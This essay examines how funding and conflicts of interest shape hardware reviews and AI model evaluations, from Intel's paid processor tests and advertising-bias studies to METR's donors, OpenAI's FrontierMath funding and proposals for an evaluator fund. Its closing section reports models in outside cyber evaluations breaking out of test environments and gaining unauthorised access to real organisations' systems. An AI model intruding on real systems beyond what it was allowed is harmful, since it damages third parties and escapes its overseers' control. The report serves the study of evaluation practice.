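The main cause was Game Mode, a setting AMD had designed for its larger Threadripper processors. It switches off half of a processor's cores, the units that work in parallel. Tom's Hardware pointed out in *Intel Stands Behind Controversial Tests That Favored Its CPU Over AMD's* that this had turned the eight-core 2700X into a four-core chip.

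The firm's co-founder, Bill Catchings (2018), apologised in *New Results Posted for Gaming Processors Testing* for not testing both modes but denied any dishonesty. He said the firm had found that Game Mode helped the Threadripper chips and had then used it on every AMD processor for consistency. The data support his claim about the Threadripper chips. In one Total War: Warhammer II test, the largest Threadripper ran at 95.1 frames per second in Game Mode and 18.2 without it.

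The firm tested the 2700X again with all its cores on and published the new results on 12 October, in an updated version of Principled Technologies' *PC gaming processor study* (2018). This is how far the 8700K led the 2700X in the three games that Hardware Unboxed had checked, with the last column worked out from the new frame rates:

| Game | First paid test | Hardware Unboxed | Paid retest |
|---|---|---|---|
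| Ashes of the Singularity | 29% | 4% | 6% |
| Far Cry 5 | 26% | 14% | 15% |
| Assassin's Creed: Origins | 36% | 8% | 8% |

The retest came within two percentage points of the independent figures each time. Hardware Unboxed had blamed slow memory settings on the AMD machines. Catchings replied that the right memory profile had been on all along, but the published instructions had left out that step. The retest changed the number of working cores and matched the channel's results, so memory probably mattered little in these games. Hardware Unboxed was right that the original figures were wrong, but seems to have missed the main reason.

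Intel's 9900K was on average 23% faster than AMD's 2700X with Game Mode on and 16% faster with it off, based on the first result listed for each of the 19 games. *New PT Data*, btarunr's article for TechPowerUp, put the corrected lead at about 12%, which is closer to how much slower the AMD chip was, and noted that Intel's chip cost 66% more. But the correction would barely have changed the "up to 50%" headline, because Intel's chip still led by 48% in Counter-Strike: Global Offensive. An "up to" figure depends on a single game, so readers can learn very little from it about the other 18.

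There is no evidence that Intel asked for Game Mode. According to Catchings, it asked for "as level a playing field as possible", and his firm also worked for AMD. Some choices favoured AMD, whose chips ran with faster memory. But Intel had little reason to look for a mistake that made its rival look slow. In its first statement, Intel described the data as consistent with results from its own laboratories. That is hard to reconcile with an error this large, unless Intel meant only the results for its own chips.

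The results Intel paid for also reached buyers eleven days before the embargoed reviews did. The firm published its configurations in detail, which TechSpot called very transparent, and outsiders used them to find the error. After the retest, Tom's Hardware's *Principled Technologies Releases Updated Test Results* noted one remaining complaint, that the 2700X still had AMD's bundled cooler while the Intel chips had a better one, though the effect may have been slight.

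### Licences and jobs

Benchmark makers can sell licences or a say in the test's design to the companies whose products they measure, as Futuremark did with 3DMark. A vendor that leaves stops paying and can tell customers to ignore the score, so the benchmark maker has a reason to keep the big vendors satisfied even if none of them asks for a particular result.

Vendors can also hire reviewers. Fudzilla's *HardOCP's Kyle Bennett joins Intel* (2019) lists several who took vendor jobs. AnandTech's founder, Anand Shimpi, went to Apple in 2014, and Ryan Shrout of PC Perspective became Intel's chief performance strategist in October 2018. Bennett joined Intel in March 2019 as "Director of Enthusiast Engagement", a year after he reported on Nvidia's GeForce Partner Program.

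A reviewer who hopes for such a job might avoid offending likely employers. Intel, however, wanted Bennett to help it win back hardware enthusiasts, and a reputation for flattery would have made him less useful. Nothing in these cases suggests that anyone softened a review to get hired, but readers can't know about a job offer until the reviewer accepts it.

### Do advertisers get better reviews?

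The best evidence on advertising's influence comes from personal finance magazines. In *Do Ads Influence Editors?*, Reuter and Zitzewitz (2005) studied which mutual funds five American publications mentioned between 1997 and 2002. Money magazine printed an annual list of 100 recommended funds. On average, it chose 3.0% of the funds run by companies that had spent over $1 million on advertising in the magazine, but only 1.3% of those run by non-advertisers.

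That gap could have an innocent explanation, since companies with good funds may advertise more. The researchers therefore predicted each fund's chance of a mention from its past returns, fees, size and star rating, along with its company's total spending on advertising. They then checked whether money spent in that particular publication made any further difference:

| Publication | Mutual funds' share of its advertising revenue | Predicted chance of a positive mention | Effect of $1 million of advertising there |
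|---|---|---|---|
| Kiplinger's Personal Finance | 28% | 0.08% | +0.1 points |
| SmartMoney | 16% | 0.2% | +0.2 points |
| Money | 15% | 0.5% | +0.2 points |
| The Wall Street Journal | 3.8% | – | None found |
| The New York Times | 1.1% | – | None found |

The percentages are small because each publication chose from thousands of funds, but $1 million in advertising roughly doubled a fund's chances of a positive mention in Kiplinger's and SmartMoney. The researchers estimate that eight or nine of the 100 places on Money's list went to advertisers' funds but would have gone to other funds without the influence of advertising. They estimate the same for more than a fifth of positive mentions in the other two magazines.

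Reuter and Zitzewitz acknowledge that they cannot completely rule out another cause, because the advertising was not randomly assigned. But companies that started advertising in Money in the six months before the list came out were also more likely to appear on it. The two newspapers, which depended much less on this industry, showed no such pattern.

Advertisers received extra praise, but the study found no clear sign that they escaped criticism. Readers lost little from this bias, because the favoured funds later performed about as well as the funds they displaced. The magazines' own methods hurt readers more than the advertisers' influence did. In Kiplinger's and SmartMoney, choosing the funds with the lowest fees would have given readers better returns than following the magazines' recommendations.

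Consumer Reports, which takes no advertising, did no better at picking funds. The American share funds it recommended trailed similar funds by 0.13 percentage points a month, although the difference was no longer statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for risk. A reviewer that refuses advertisements has one less reason to favour a product, but its tests can still be poor.

An earlier study by Reuter found a bias in wine reviews that could easily occur in a hardware laboratory. Wine Spectator claimed to taste wines blind, but compared with a magazine that took no advertising, it rated advertisers slightly higher than other producers. About half of the difference came from more selective retasting of advertisers' wines.

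Hardware reviewers also repeat tests that produce surprising results. Suppose a frame-rate test has a random error with a standard deviation of 2%. A reviewer repeats an advertiser's test whenever the first result is below the card's true speed, and publishes the second result instead. The first results that survive are on average 1.6% too high, while the second ones are correct on average. Each group makes up half of the published results:

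(0.5 × 1.6%) + (0.5 × 0%) = 0.8%

The advertiser's cards gain nearly 1% even though every published number is a real measurement. A fixed rule for when to repeat a test would prevent this if it applied to every vendor.

### Do owners sway reviews?

In *Does Conflict of Interest Lead to Biased Coverage?*, DellaVigna and Hermle (2017) studied film reviews in publications owned by News Corp and Time Warner, which also made films. News Corp's publications rated films from its own studio, 20th Century Fox, higher than other studios' films, which at first sight looks like bias.

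But critics at those publications might just have liked the kind of film Fox made. When the researchers used individual ratings from online platforms to match films and allow for such differences in taste, the apparent favouritism disappeared. Their estimates were precise enough to rule out a bias of even one extra star for every 13 films (about 0.08 stars per film) on a four-star scale. They suggest that the publications' reputations were too valuable to risk, that the way conglomerates are organised protected the critics, or that a better review would have earned the studio too little.

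Owners may have more influence on other kinds of coverage than the film result suggests. *Impact of Media Ownership on News Coverage* found that after News Corp bought The Wall Street Journal in 2007, the Journal's reporting on News Corp's competitors became significantly more negative than comparable reporting in The New York Times.

None of these studies tested hardware reviews, and their findings apply only partly. A specialist hardware site that relies on advertising from chip and component makers is closer to Kiplinger's than to a national newspaper. However, a false frame rate is easier to expose than a poor fund recommendation, because rival reviewers soon measure the same card, while it takes years to learn whether a fund was a good choice.

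Bias is more likely where the products are nearly equal. Reuter and Zitzewitz argue that favouring an advertiser does a publication little harm when it has many similar funds to choose from. Graphics cards with the same Nvidia chip from different board makers are just as hard to tell apart, so a reviewer could give an award to an advertiser's card without misleading anyone about its speed. The conflict of interest in the film study is less relevant here, since the large publishers of hardware reviews don't usually make graphics cards.

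Researchers could test hardware reviews in the same way, and with better data, by comparing each site's recommendations with its advertising while controlling for every product's speed, noise and price. DellaVigna and Hermle's result is a reason to control for taste too, since a site with many Nvidia advertisements may recommend Nvidia's cards because its readers care about ray tracing.

### Commissions and sponsors

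A site that earns commissions when readers buy through its links gets paid whichever vendor wins, so commissions put less pressure on a comparison than advertising does. But a reviewer earns nothing by telling readers to keep their old card, and usually earns more when they buy an expensive product. At a 4% commission, a site would earn about $21 from a reader who bought the 9900K at $530 and about $13 from one who bought the 2700X at $319.

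Tom's Hardware's 2018 report on the retest advised people to wait for independent reviews, but one commenter complained that the site was also promoting the 9900K among its best deals. Another suspected that reviewers would recommend the chip to get a bigger commission from Amazon, then conceded that a site might earn more by advising people to spend the money on a better graphics card. That is a fair point, because the commission depends on the whole purchase, and a buyer with a fixed budget may spend it all either way. These comments don't show that commissions changed a verdict.

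A sponsor of a YouTube video pays for a message inside it, which the presenter often reads out. This ties the sponsor to the reviewer more closely than when software selects the advertisements on a website. The conflict of interest is worst when the sponsor makes the product under review or a competing one, and viewers can judge it only if they know who paid.

Gamers Nexus links to a public page of its policies on review samples, advertising, travel and errors, including in the description of Burke's *Get It Together, Intel*, a critical review of an Intel processor. Critics can use the page to hold the channel to its policies, though it can't prove that the channel follows them.

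### Money from readers

Digital Foundry, which analyses how games run on different hardware, changed owners several times but stayed close to its original subject. It started in 2004, and its YouTube channel began in 2015 as a joint venture with the publisher Gamer Network. Gamer Network later passed to ReedPop and then, in 2024, to IGN, a large games site. Digital Foundry's owner, Richard Leadbetter, says in The Game Business' *Digital Foundry leaves IGN* that he had wanted full independence since ReedPop owned Gamer Network.

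In August 2025 Digital Foundry bought out IGN's share. Kotaku reported that Digital Foundry's main funding would now come from supporters on Patreon, a website where people make regular payments to creators. The outlet told viewers, in a statement quoted by Aftermath, that it would "answer to nobody but you, the audience", although an outside investor, Gamer Network's co-founder Rupert Loman, had helped to pay for the deal. Neither he nor the supporters had any obvious stake in which graphics card won a comparison.

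Reader payments make it hard for any one person to put financial pressure on a reviewer. If 5,000 people pay the same amount and one leaves, the reviewer loses 0.02% of that income, whereas a single vendor might account for a tenth of a site's advertising revenue. But readers can still pressure a reviewer as a group when many of them want the same thing. People who have just spent $500 on a card may not like hearing that it was a bad choice, and an angry video about an unpopular company may attract more paying supporters than a careful review that finds nothing wrong.

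Charging readers can also make a reviewer's results harder to check. Alcorn's *Tom's Hardware's 30th Anniversary* (2026) appears beside an offer of premium membership, which includes access to Bench, the site's database of test results. The database is expensive to build, and selling access to it keeps the site more independent than selling advertisements to chip makers. But readers who don't pay have fewer results to compare with those from other sites.

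### Why HardOCP and AnandTech stopped

HardOCP's closure shows that a publication can depend too much on its founder. When Bennett left for Intel in 2019, he chose not to sell the site. The Technovore's *HardOCP ceases publication* (2019) quotes him as saying he did not want it turned into something "that I would not be proud of". Knight adds in *Pioneering tech site HardOCP returns in limited capacity* that Bennett wanted something new after more than two decades in the same job. Bennett gave no financial reason for closing the site.

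To avoid a conflict of interest when he joined Intel, Bennett stopped HardOCP's news and reviews, sold its forum to a company he trusted, and removed the advertising and commission links. He kept the existing articles. TechPowerUp's *Kyle Bennett of HardOCP Joins Intel as Director of Enthusiast Engagement* (2019) reports that volunteers would run the forum, with money from Patreon. HardOCP returned nearly three years later as more of a personal blog. Closing it protected its reputation, but readers lost one of the few sites that had repeatedly challenged graphics card makers.

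AnandTech closed for commercial reasons. On 30 August 2024, its editor-in-chief announced in *End of the Road* (Smith, 2024) that the site was closing after 27 years and 21,500 articles. He wrote that the market for written technology journalism "is not what it once was". He also said that the publisher, Future, and its predecessor, Purch, had allowed complete editorial freedom, and that a more controlling publisher could have made more money from the site.

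AnandTech therefore had editorial independence but not enough income to continue. Its long technical articles took a lot of work, while Smith saw changes in advertising and social media making shallow, sensational reporting more profitable. ServeTheHome, a surviving competitor, faced the same problem. In *Farewell to AnandTech After Over 27 Years* (2024), its editor wondered whether publishing one article a day was still the right model, because each had to attract a very large audience. Making YouTube videos as well doubled the pressure.

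Future also owns PC Gamer and Tom's Hardware, which Smith called AnandTech's "formidable opposition". Some AnandTech writers moved to Tom's Hardware, and reviewers at these publications may still disagree freely. But there are fewer independent sources of money than publications, and one company's decision to cut costs can affect several publications at once.

Smith had promised that Future would keep AnandTech's articles online "indefinitely", so that people could go on reading and citing them. Sims reports in *AnandTech's 27-year archive has vanished, but someone uploaded a 74 GB backup* that they stayed online for a little over 11 months. After that, the site's address led only to its forums. The FPS Review's *Anandtech's Archives Disappear Without a Trace* found no notice explaining the removal.

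The lost pages included test results as well as opinions. AnandTech had published the 2013 study of phones that sped up during benchmarks and the 2018 measurements of Huawei's phones, and anyone who wants to check those figures now needs a saved copy. Much of the material survives only because someone outside the company made the 74-gigabyte backup.

Digital Foundry negotiated to keep its old work when it left IGN. According to Kotaku, the deal included the articles it had published on Eurogamer, so those articles no longer depend on its former owner to stay available.

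## Who should pay AI evaluators?

Advertisers and shops pay for much hardware reviewing because reviews bring them customers. A report on whether a model might sabotage its developer's research brings in very few customers, so the evaluators who write such reports get their money from the developers they assess, donors, governments, investors, and clients who want a model tested for their own use.

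### What the evaluators accept

METR relies on donors including the Packard Foundation, the Pew Charitable Trusts, UK AISI and individuals from the trading firm Jane Street. A small part of its income comes from a contract to advise the European AI Office. It takes no money from AI companies and can't accept donations made or directed by employees of the leading developers. AI companies do give it free tokens, which it uses for research and engineering as well as evaluations.

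Gyges objects that tokens are the main product AI companies sell, and that an organisation accepting millions of dollars' worth of them is not financially independent. The objection is weaker for tokens used to test a model, which work like a review sample because an evaluator can't run the tests without them. Tokens for METR's own engineering are closer to a donation, because METR would otherwise have to buy them. METR could answer much of the criticism by paying for its engineering tokens and publishing what each company gives.

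Apollo Research generally asks the organisations it works for to pay a fair market price, according to *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), and refuses work whose payment depends on the outcome. Apart from these fees, it takes no grants or investments from organisations it evaluates or expects to evaluate. Staff with a financial interest in a company stay out of that company's evaluation.

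Transluce takes no fee for its OpenAI pilot, but OpenAI gives it computing power, devices and a workspace. When OpenAI approves Transluce's team, it may screen the members for conflicts of interest. OpenAI has a fair reason to exclude people with ties to competitors, but it is odd for the company being assessed to judge whether its assessors are impartial.

Governments pay for some testing directly, as the UK does through UK AISI (Moody, 2026, *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"*). Developers can't cut AISI's budget after an unwelcome result, but ministers can, and they may want their own country's AI industry to look good.

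*Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that consulting firms such as Booz Allen test AI systems for clients. A client about to rely on a model wants accurate findings, so the evaluator is under little pressure to skew them. But the client has no reason to publish what it learns, and little reason to pay for research into harms to other people.

### OpenAI and FrontierMath

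In November 2024 Epoch AI announced FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems commissioned from mathematicians. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its model o3 had solved 25% of them, compared with about 2% for earlier models. A new version of the FrontierMath paper came out the same day and acknowledged OpenAI's support, which earlier versions had not mentioned.

*FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a January 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, complained that many of the mathematicians who contributed to the benchmark had not known who was paying for it. They had signed confidentiality agreements and been told not to email about the problems or put them into online editors, in case the questions leaked. OpenAI, whose models the benchmark would test, already had most of the questions and answers. By 21 January the business magazine Fortune had covered the dispute in Meyer's *'Manipulative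 and disgraceful': OpenAI's critics seize on math benchmarking scandal* (2025).

Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* then set out the terms. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them all. It would have the solutions to 250 and only the questions for the other 50. Epoch AI could test any company's models on the problems and publish the results, but needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else. Epoch AI had also needed permission to name OpenAI as the funder, which it got only shortly before the o3 announcement.

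Epoch AI was responsible for some of the silence. The contract allowed it to tell contributors that an AI company was paying, but it told only some of them. Epoch AI's Tamay Besiroglu, replying under the LessWrong post, called this a mistake and wrote that the group should have negotiated harder. He added that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems.

Several readers were unimpressed by a verbal promise, and one contributor doubted that anyone could check even a written one. Others pointed out that OpenAI could benefit without training on any of the problems. A developer that has the problems can test dozens of experimental models on them and keep the methods that score best, which its competitors can't do.

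Nobody showed that OpenAI had done either. Epoch AI's lead mathematician thought the 25% score was genuine, but said Epoch had to finish a set of held-out problems before it could vouch for the score.

Fifty held-out problems allow only a rough check. Suppose a model solves 25% of the 250 problems whose solutions OpenAI has, and 15% of the other 50. The standard error of that 10-point gap is:

√(0.25 × 0.75 ÷ 250 + 0.15 × 0.85 ÷ 50) = 5.7 points

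The gap is less than twice its standard error, so it could easily be due to chance. This test could miss even a fairly large gain from a developer seeing the solutions.

Epoch AI promised to disclose industry funding and data access publicly, and to tell future contributors about both before they took part. This addresses the secrecy but still lets a developer own the test, which was probably the more serious fault, and OpenAI had already commissioned a further set of harder problems. OpenAI's money would have done much less damage if Epoch AI had kept the solutions from OpenAI and named its funder from the start. One commenter on the LessWrong post estimated that the benchmark cost between $400,000 and $2 million, which is very little for OpenAI to pay for a well-known test and most of its answers.

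### Fees, and the client who can leave

Apollo Research's rules protect the result of the current contract, but they can't do much about the next one. Suppose a developer buys $1 million of work a year from an evaluator, and the chance that the developer switches to another evaluator next year is 10% after a mild report and 40% after a harsh one. A harsh report then costs the evaluator an expected $300,000 more in revenue than a mild one, even though no contract mentions results.

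Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, give the example of Arthur Andersen. The firm audited the energy company Enron while earning millions from it in consulting fees, and ignored signs of fraud. They also warn about assessors who depend on regular work from one AI company. An evaluator can normally reduce that dependence by finding more clients, but there are only a handful of leading AI developers.

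Still, there is a good case for charging developers fees. Fee income grows with the demand for testing, and the companies that create the risk pay to have it examined. An evaluator that charges nothing still needs money for salaries, and may cut corners if it runs short. An evaluator that charges developers can also still criticize them. Apollo Research, for example, publicly complained about its access at OpenAI while the two were still negotiating.

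### Donors with other investments

In July 2025, Koivula and Tlaie called philanthropic money unpredictable and insufficient, but it is no longer scarce for METR. METR's *Updates* records commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. That is roughly $2 million for each member of its staff, which Gyges puts at about 35 people. The commitments may cover several years, and less famous evaluators can't expect to raise as much, but METR at least could afford to refuse a developer's money for a long time.

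Critics worry more about where the donations come from. Their complaint often involves effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how donations and careers can do the most good. Many of its members regard advanced AI as a grave danger. Bak-Coleman (2026) writes in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* that billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund the charities that set up evaluators, while staff move between the companies, charities and evaluators. Bak-Coleman asks how people would feel if the companies were BP and Shell and the evaluators were called "Cleaner Futures".

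Gyges traces one such circle around METR:

- Coefficient Giving is the main charity funding nonprofit work on AI, and its primary funders are investors in Anthropic.
- Its former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei.
- Under its earlier name, Open Philanthropy, it funded the research group from which METR split off.
- It later funded a programme at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, and that programme gave METR $10 million.

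Gyges suspects that Coefficient Giving always meant the RAND money for METR, but admits to having no proof.

These links are real, but they could bias a report in either direction. A donor with shares in Anthropic would lose money if METR published something damning about the company. But people mostly fund research on AI catastrophes because they think catastrophes are likely, and reassuring results may disappoint them. Readers can't assume that these biases cancel out. Evaluators face accusations both of being too close to the companies and of belonging to a movement that exaggerates the danger.

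METR's rule against money from developers' employees does not mention investors. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, finds a similar gap in AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations. Under AEF-1, an evaluator's donors can own undisclosed stakes in AI companies. Evaluators could fix this fairly easily by listing the share of their income from each large donor and asking those donors to declare their holdings.

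### Friends, spouses and former colleagues

METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from Constellation, a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges credits METR for its candour but thinks the disclosure understates the problem. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people being audited would normally have to withdraw, and Gyges doubts that METR could meet that standard at Anthropic.

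Curi reports that METR investigated the Hugging Face incident and that one of the lead outside investigators is married to Paul Christiano, who then joined the board of OpenAI's foundation. A METR spokesperson said he joined after the investigation ended. That rules out a formal overlap, though it would also help to know when discussions about the board seat began. Curi also mentions an Anthropic employee who left to work at METR.

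AI companies and safety officials reply that the research community has always been small and close-knit, and that people from the leading laboratories are well suited to judging what models can do. Both points are true, and banning everyone with such ties would remove many of the people who understand the systems best. Barring them only from assessing the work of their former employers, spouses and close friends would lose much less expertise.

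AEF-1 deals with only part of this. Its checklist includes a question about whether anyone is employed by the developer or a direct competitor while working on an evaluation. Bak-Coleman points out that this does not cover people who have just left a company, have recently finished consulting for it or are discussing a job there. The scientific journal PNAS, by comparison, asks its authors about interests from the previous 48 months.

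One member of METR's team for the November assessment of Anthropic was discussing a job with the company, and the checklist still correctly recorded "No". Bak-Coleman found this in METR's disclosures, so readers of the full report could learn about it. AEF-1 also has a general rule that relevant conflicts must be disclosed, which arguably covers such talks. But disclosure is a weak remedy here. Someone who hopes to join a company should not assess it, and METR could have given that person other work.

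Bak-Coleman's other examples include Tom Cunningham, who left OpenAI for METR and is credited in the report that assessed OpenAI and three other companies. His recent job at OpenAI does not appear in that report's AEF-1 checklist.

Ties to a competitor can matter as much as ties to the company under test. Anthropic invested in April 2025 in Goodfire, which is now one of the evaluators working inside OpenAI. If Anthropic still holds the stake, AEF-1 requires Goodfire to disclose it but does not forbid the work. American heart specialists follow a stricter rule when writing treatment guidelines. A panel member with ties to the maker of a competing drug may discuss the affected recommendations but not vote on them. The risk with Goodfire is probably small, because nothing public suggests that Anthropic has any control over it and its main task is to help OpenAI's researchers.

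METR's conflict-of-interest policy, which Bak-Coleman quotes, has a better test than any checklist. The policy has staff write down every potential conflict in full, then ask whether a reasonable outsider who read it would have "materially less trust in the assessment". The weakness is that METR answers the question itself. Gyges suggests that METR hire an accounting firm to review its conflicts publicly. METR has just raised $71 million, so the expense would be modest.

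### What happened when auditors stopped working for their clients

The best evidence on paying assessors comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, plants there with a high potential to pollute have had to hire an outside auditor each year to measure their emissions. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state regulator to test a different system over two years. They took 473 plants and randomly assigned about half of them to new rules:

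1. The researchers chose each plant's auditor at random, and the plant had to accept the choice.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees. Plants under the old system reported paying about 24,000, which was usually too little to cover the cost of taking the measurements.
3. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
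4. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the repeat ones. The least accurate quarter earned 35,000 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the most accurate half 52,500.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also made surprise visits to plants under the old rules, so the researchers could compare the auditors' honesty in both groups. These figures, worked out from their estimates, show how many readings were within the legal limit:

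| Rules | According to the auditors | According to the repeat visits | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 84.5% | 55.7% | 28.8 points |
| New | 66.9% | 61.5% | 5.4 points |

The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Pollution fell too, mostly at the dirtiest plants, presumably because their owners expected the regulator to learn the truth.

Several audit firms worked under the old and new rules at the same time, and they reported fewer plants within the limit under the new rules. So the improvement did not come from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones. This suggests that an assessor's terms of work can matter at least as much as the assessor's character, which is relevant to the arguments about METR's staff.

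The experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from the change in payment. Every plant in the new group got all the changes at once, and the sample was too small to test each one separately. Duflo and colleagues also doubt that the changes would work alone. If a plant can still choose its auditor, a reputation for leniency brings in business even when a central pool pays the fee. If nobody repeats the measurements, a well-paid auditor can invent them and keep the money that measuring would have cost. There is some evidence that the second-year bonuses helped, but it comes from comparing one year with another, and other things may have changed in between.

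Their cost estimates suggest that higher pay alone was not enough. An auditor who had been inventing readings would have had to spend about 26,000 rupees more to do the work properly, but the new fee was only 21,000 rupees higher than the old price, so honest work would have left such an auditor about 5,000 rupees worse off on average. The repeat visits, or the fear of losing future work because of them, must also have given auditors a strong reason to do honest work.

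### A fund that developers pay into

Koivula and Tlaie propose something close to the first half of the Gujarat reform. AI developers would pay into a common fund run by an independent nonprofit, and the fund would choose and pay the assessors. Each company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. Koivula and Tlaie put the leading companies' spending at $19 billion to $100 billion each, which gives:

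0.0005 × $19 billion = $9.5 million

0.0005 × $100 billion = $50 million

Four companies would therefore provide between $38 million and $200 million, enough to support several organisations the size of METR. But basing payments on capital spending would let a developer that rents its computers pay less than one that builds data centres, so spending on computing, rented or owned, would be a fairer basis.

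This is the most promising of the proposals, because developers would pay without choosing who receives the money. But the fund could replace several smaller clients with a single powerful one. Its contributors would all prefer lenient evaluators, and an evaluator it dropped might find no other client. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own association, start the fund and provide the first money. Developers would then have the most influence while the fund was writing its rules.

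Koivula and Tlaie also want assessors to rotate after a set period. Gujarat's old system already barred auditors from working at one plant for more than three consecutive years, yet they still falsely reported more than a quarter of readings as within the pollution limit. Drawing the assessor at random from a list of qualified organisations would do more. The study had 42 audit firms to draw from in its first year. Far fewer organisations can examine an unreleased AI model, but even a draw between three would stop a company from picking the most lenient.

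The fund would also need something like the repeat visits, at a higher rate than in Gujarat. An audit team there could handle up to 15 plants a year. If each audit has a 20% chance of a repeat visit, a team that does 15 audits has about a 4% chance (0.8¹⁵) of avoiding one all year. At the same rate, an AI evaluator that completes four assessments a year would have a 41% chance of going the year unchecked. Checking half of the assessments would reduce that to 6%.

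A second team could rerun a sample of the first team's tests or reread a sample of the same records. The accuracy bonus would be harder to copy, because honest experts can disagree about how close a model is to automating research, while laboratories that measure the same chimney should get nearly the same number. If pay depended on agreement, evaluators would have a reason to guess what the second team would conclude.

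Changing who pays would also leave developers in control of access. Anthropic paid METR nothing for the November assessment and could still redact it heavily. In October Anthropic wrote that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess and should not depend on it financially or operationally. An evaluator that needs a developer's permission to see the model arguably depends on that developer operationally, even if a fund pays all its salaries. Companies that join a fund would therefore have to accept whichever assessor it sends and give that assessor the access the work requires.

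## What did testers get wrong themselves, and how did they correct it?

Reviewers with good pay and full access can still get results wrong, and even accurate measurements can mislead readers. The first reviewers to test ATI's Radeon 8500 in Quake III Arena measured its frame rates accurately, but didn't know that the driver was secretly lowering picture quality. Tom's Hardware later greyed out its older scores instead of deleting them, so readers could still see how much the revised driver had changed the results.

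### Linus Tech Tips

In August 2023 Linus Tech Tips was the most popular YouTube channel about PC hardware, with 15.6 million subscribers. During a tour of its lab, an employee compared its reviews favourably with those of Gamers Nexus and Hardware Unboxed. According to The FPS Review, the employee meant that Linus Tech Tips ran new benchmarks for every review, while the others reused older graphics card results.

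Gamers Nexus replied on 14 August with a 44-minute video that accused Linus Tech Tips of "significant and frequent data errors" and of putting quantity before quality, according to PC Gamer's *The recent criticism of Linus Tech Tips, explained*. In one example, reported in Appuals' *Gamers Nexus Expose Linus Tech Tips For Quantity Over Quality [Updated Reply]*, the channel's founder, Linus Sebastian, told viewers that a Noctua cooler could handle anything, but a chart in his video showed an Intel processor overheating and slowing down with that cooler.

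Gamers Nexus suspected that Linus Tech Tips' business ties with Noctua had influenced the verdict. The error may also have happened because nobody compared the script with the chart, which would fit the complaint about haste. Gamers Nexus had something to gain from the accusation because the two channels compete for viewers, but anyone could check this error by watching the video.

Running fresh tests for every review is a good principle because drivers and games change. But Tom's Hardware needs roughly 20 hours to test a processor, so comparing ten chips takes about 200 hours of machine time if the reviewer retests them all, and about 20 if nine of the results already exist. A channel that insists on fresh data and publishes on a tight schedule has little time for checking, so the practice the employee boasted about may have contributed to the errors.

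The other complaint concerned Billet Labs, which had sent the channel a prototype cooler for a PC's processor and graphics card. Billet Labs had built the cooler for Nvidia's RTX 3090, but the channel tested it on an RTX 4090. One of the channel's writers said the company had told them the cooler would work with the newer card, though the company "didn't know how well". The cooler worked badly, and Sebastian told viewers that its advantages over other coolers were negligible. Some of his staff wanted to repeat the test with the right card, but he refused.

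Sebastian later argued that the cooler, which cost $841 to pre-order, was a waste of money whatever temperatures it reached. That is a fair reason to advise against buying it. But he had also judged how well it cooled, which required testing it on the right graphics card. He could have kept the buying advice and withdrawn the cooling results until someone repeated the test.

The channel then auctioned the prototype for charity instead of returning it, which Sebastian blamed on a miscommunication. Billet Labs says it learned of the sale on 10 August and objected within half an hour, but heard nothing more for four days, until two hours after the Gamers Nexus video came out. Sebastian then offered to pay for it.

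At first Sebastian admitted some "sloppiness" but objected to how quickly people had turned on the channel. He said the channel's lab team was still developing its processes, and pointed to the correction notes under some videos as evidence of openness. Those notes help new viewers who read them, but people who have already watched a video rarely return for corrections. By 16 August the channel had published an apology and stopped production for a week. The pause was a better response than more notes because it gave the staff time to work on the cause of the errors.

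### Why several testers are better than one

Rival reviewers often catch mistakes because they have measured the same product on different machines, as Hardware Unboxed had in the case of the processor tests Intel paid for.

Assume that each outlet has a 10% chance of publishing a badly wrong figure, and that the outlets' mistakes are unrelated. The chance that most of them are wrong falls quickly as their number grows:

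| Outlets | Chance that most are wrong |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 3 | 2.8% |
| 5 | 0.9% |

A reader who takes the middle figure from five reviews is therefore fairly safe. But agreement is much less reassuring if the outlets could all have made the same mistake. The reviewers who tested the Radeon 8500 with Quake III all used the same game and ATI's drivers, so their results could agree and still mislead. If there is a 3% chance that a driver skews every reviewer's results, adding more reviewers can't reduce the risk below 3%. HardOCP had to change the test to expose ATI's driver, because repeating it would have produced the same misleading result.

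Two outlets can also get different results without either making a mistake, because one may have used a faster processor or tested a more demanding part of a game. A gap between their results is therefore only a reason to investigate.

### An AI test that reached real companies

In 2026, several AI developers relied on the same outside evaluator, the security company Irregular, and a fault in its test environment affected at least three of them. Irregular builds simulated computer networks to test how well models can hack. In one type of exercise, the model has to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of information.

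Anthropic told its Claude models that they were in a simulation without internet access. Because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the models did have access, and some broke into real systems. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reports that a search of 141,006 test runs found six in which models had gained unauthorised access to systems belonging to three organisations. Anthropic had reached two of the organisations, and neither had noticed the break-ins.

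Anthropic began its search only after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and reached Hugging Face. Within days, OpenAI (2026) reported that one of its models had also attacked a real website during an Irregular test. Meta then reported a similar case. Cyber Daily's *O for a muse of fire* (2026) reports that Irregular attributed it to the same problem with the test environment.

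In one exercise, the fictional target had the same name as a real internet domain. Irregular normally checks for such matches, but its first review missed this one. It now plans to check the names again before each run, since someone could register a matching domain after the engineers design the test.

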